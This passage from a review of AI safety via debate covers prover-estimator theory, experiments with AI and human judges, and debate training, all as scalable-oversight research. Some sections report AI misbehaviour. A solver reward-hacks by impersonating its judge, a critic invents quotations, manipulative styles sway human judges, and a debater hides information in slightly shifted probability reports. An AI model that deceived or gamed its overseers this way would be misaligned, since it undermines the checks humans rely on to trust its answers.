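- If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable argument, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to (share of questions Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computing power. If Alice is right on 80% of questions, Bob can therefore limit her reward to just over 80% of what honesty guarantees. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

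The second result doesn't require stability, so unstable arguments can't help a dishonest Alice. But an honest Alice whose only argument is unstable may lose. Stability also determines how many debates training needs. Random challenges need about q^d debates to give a useful signal, where q is the number of subclaims in a round and d is the number of rounds, while the new protocol needs about ρ^d. For two rounds of ten subclaims that must all be true, both need about 100 debates, so the new protocol has no advantage. If ρ were 4, it would need about 16.

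The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the method that constructs it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. Bob also needs abilities similar to Alice's. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original paper's definition of stability.

Discussing Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always thought the difficulty was accepting sound arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and said the protocol does not solve the original examples. The protocol excludes any argument in which small errors add up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

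Barnes would prefer a protocol that could recognize when debaters would know where any flaw was. Mathematicians, for instance, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. Barnes also thinks obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare, and that debaters in the 2020 experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent evidence. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

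### When the judge can't see the evidence

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits rather than on language. A judge network identified the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, so its advantage depended partly on the liar having to commit to a claim.

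Researchers later tested debates about stories that the judge had not read. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Their confidence also predicted their accuracy better.

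*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Part of this benefit may come from showing the judge the right passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) confirmed that debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked the text, but found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

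### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the harder case. One model solved a programming or visual logic problem and defended its answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In their version of consultancy, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

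The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, improved with debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
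| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs with no significant gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Those judges also verified much less when given a critique, and summarized the critique instead. A readable critique can therefore discourage checking. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

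Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. This differs greatly from the theory, in which many rounds narrow a dispute to a single claim that the judge can check.

### How human judges do

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

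The study was designed so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. Even after reading the debate, judges chose the wrong one of two statements about 42% of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

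Presentation can also sway people when the evidence stays the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side argued manipulatively, for example by adding jargon, writing more or using fallacies. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

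The manipulation worked for whichever side used it, so it could help the right answer as well as the wrong one. The experiment was too small to show which styles worked. It may also overstate the typical effect of manipulation, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

### What training for approval teaches

Debaters trained against a judge have a reason to find such weaknesses, as does any model that learns from human approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Under that kind of training, nobody has an incentive to point out the mistakes.

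Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested trained debaters on 433 questions about stories. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% over training, and the judge became more accurate. The judge also sided more often with a model trained as a consultant, in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but that model increasingly repeated the same quotations. What the debaters learned also worked better on an untrained judge than what the consultant learned, which suggests that the debaters relied less on the weaknesses of one judge.

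Kenton and colleagues did much more training, using competition-style math problems. In the baseline, a weaker model judged each solution, and its verdict was the only reward for correctness. The solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

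Adding a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

Two legibility requirements had opposite effects. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting this preference, though Kenton and colleagues worry that they also keep it from explaining subtle errors. In a separate test without a critic, requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell rapidly after the peak. The format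 may have taken effort away from the math.

The critic still learned some bad habits. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but objecting earned more reward, and it began to quibble over the wording of problems. When the judge was even weaker, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for some of that judge's weakness.

### Does a debate reveal why a model believes something?

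A debater can win with an argument that doesn't match the reasons behind its answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to argue differently from how it thought, because a layperson may need a chain of small steps that an expert never used. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge saw only the debaters' prepared statements, not their chains of thought.

If a judge only needs the answer, it may not matter whether a debater's claims explain its belief, just as this hardly matters in prover-verifier games. If an able opponent has every reason to expose a false claim and fails to, the claim is more likely to be true. The judge relies on the opponent's ability to find mistakes rather than on the debater's openness. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous because they keep the opponent from finding those mistakes.

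The difference matters more when the question is about the model itself. If a model has deleted a file, a debate might establish that deleting it was reasonable without showing why the model did it. An opponent that sees only the same records may be unable to refute a plausible but false explanation of the motive. Asking about consequences avoids part of this difficulty. Barnes and Christiano want a model to disclose the effects it expects from a plan it recommends, and a similar model arguing the other side may also know about those effects.

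Debaters can also influence a judge who reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes debaters who choose among true arguments to serve some other goal. For instance, a model that truthfully defends a medicine might take all its examples from one company's products.

Their mathematical example uses doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can convey information about an unrelated matter by shifting each report slightly, with little effect on its chance of winning. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds to detect persistent shifts. This gives the judge more work and addresses only this way of conveying information.
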